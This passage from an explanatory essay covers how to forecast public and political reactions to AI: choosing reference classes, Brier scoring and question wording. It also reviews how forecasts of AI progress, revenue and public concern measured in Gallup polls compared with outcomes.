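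A forecasting question should also have an uncertain answer. Most Americans already say that AI is developing too fast, so asking whether a majority will say so next year is nearly pointless. A better question is whether the share will be above the 64% that Ortutay and Sanders reported in October.

Forecasters get a starting estimate from a reference class, the set of past cases they consider comparable to the new one. The class has to include cases that drew little reaction. A forecaster who remembers only ChatGPT and DeepSeek will expect a huge reaction to every release, but Gemini drew little interest on Bluesky, and DALL·E drew much less interest than ChatGPT. For forecasting how much attention a release will get, a sensible class would be every release by the leading companies over the past two years, taken from a list that someone made before looking at the results. For an incident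 such as the Hugging Face breach, the class should consist of earlier security failures and industrial accidents, and the forecaster should acknowledge that few of them involved AI. For a polling question, the best class is usually past changes in the same poll.

A simple way to score a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance scores 0.04 if it doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so she needs to answer many questions.

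Some forecasting questions are less precise than they look. A reader of Soares's essay had set up a market, then at 7%, on whether a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. After September 2026, one could argue that this had happened, but also that a resignation isn't the kind of event the question meant, or that the researchers who spoke out already took the risk seriously.

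### How such forecasts have fared

Very few forecasts of how the public or lawmakers will react to AI have been scored. The best record comes from an AI Digest survey that asked people in late 2024 and early 2025 to make predictions for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the answers of 421 forecasters, most with some experience in AI. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

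| | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 2% (24% soon afterwards) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right about the mathematics, far too low on revenue and about three times too high on public concern. Some had predicted that concern would exceed 5%, expecting job losses and worries about safety to cause a surge. People who follow AI closely may assume that others will soon care as much as they do. The forecasters did not simply exaggerate AI's importance, since they underestimated revenue.

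The concern result is less exact than it looks because Gallup publishes whole percentages and marks anything below 0.5% with an asterisk. Two months at 1% and two asterisks, each counted as 0.25%, would average exactly 0.625%. In a poll of about a thousand people, 1% is about ten people. The forecasts were clearly too high, but the exact size of the error is unknown.

Other groups also leaned high, though less so. Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts, had a final estimate of 1.15% on the same question (*What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*). On Manifold, bettors at one point put a 34% chance on a result above 2%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the project's own staff did particularly well on public concern compared with other forecasters. One of them was Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 had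 written a long forecast of the years to 2026. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he got the technology eerily right and the social effects mostly wrong, as he has acknowledged. His better result for 2025 may mean he learned from this, but it is only one question.

The record is thinner still for politics. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review published by an investor, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Most concern companies and technology. Two forecasts for 2026 concerned political reactions to AI, and both were graded as partial hits. The first predicted that opposition to data centres would sway some of that year's elections. Data centres became a campaign issue and their critics won primaries, but the November results were not in when the report came out. The second predicted that President Trump would issue an executive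 order against state AI laws. Two forecasts, graded by the people who made them, are not enough to show whether political reactions are predictable.

Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025) is a harder test that is still under way. It asks about January 2028, and in August 2025 its forecasters expected 19.3%. By July 2026 they had cut their estimate by two fifths, to 11.7%, while AI was becoming much more capable. One reason listed on the page for a lower forecast is that technology had stayed below 0.5% despite the previous three years.

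The share of people naming AI in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* is still low. It was below 0.5% in the July 2026 poll and 1% in the next two, apparently from August and September. In the latest poll, 30% named the government or poor leadership and 10% named immigration. A forecast based on the poll's own history would be near 1%. To reach the 11.7% estimate, the share naming AI would have to grow about twelvefold in some sixteen months. That estimate makes sense only if forecasters see a substantial chance of an event that would make AI one of the country's leading worries, such as mass layoffs or a serious accident.
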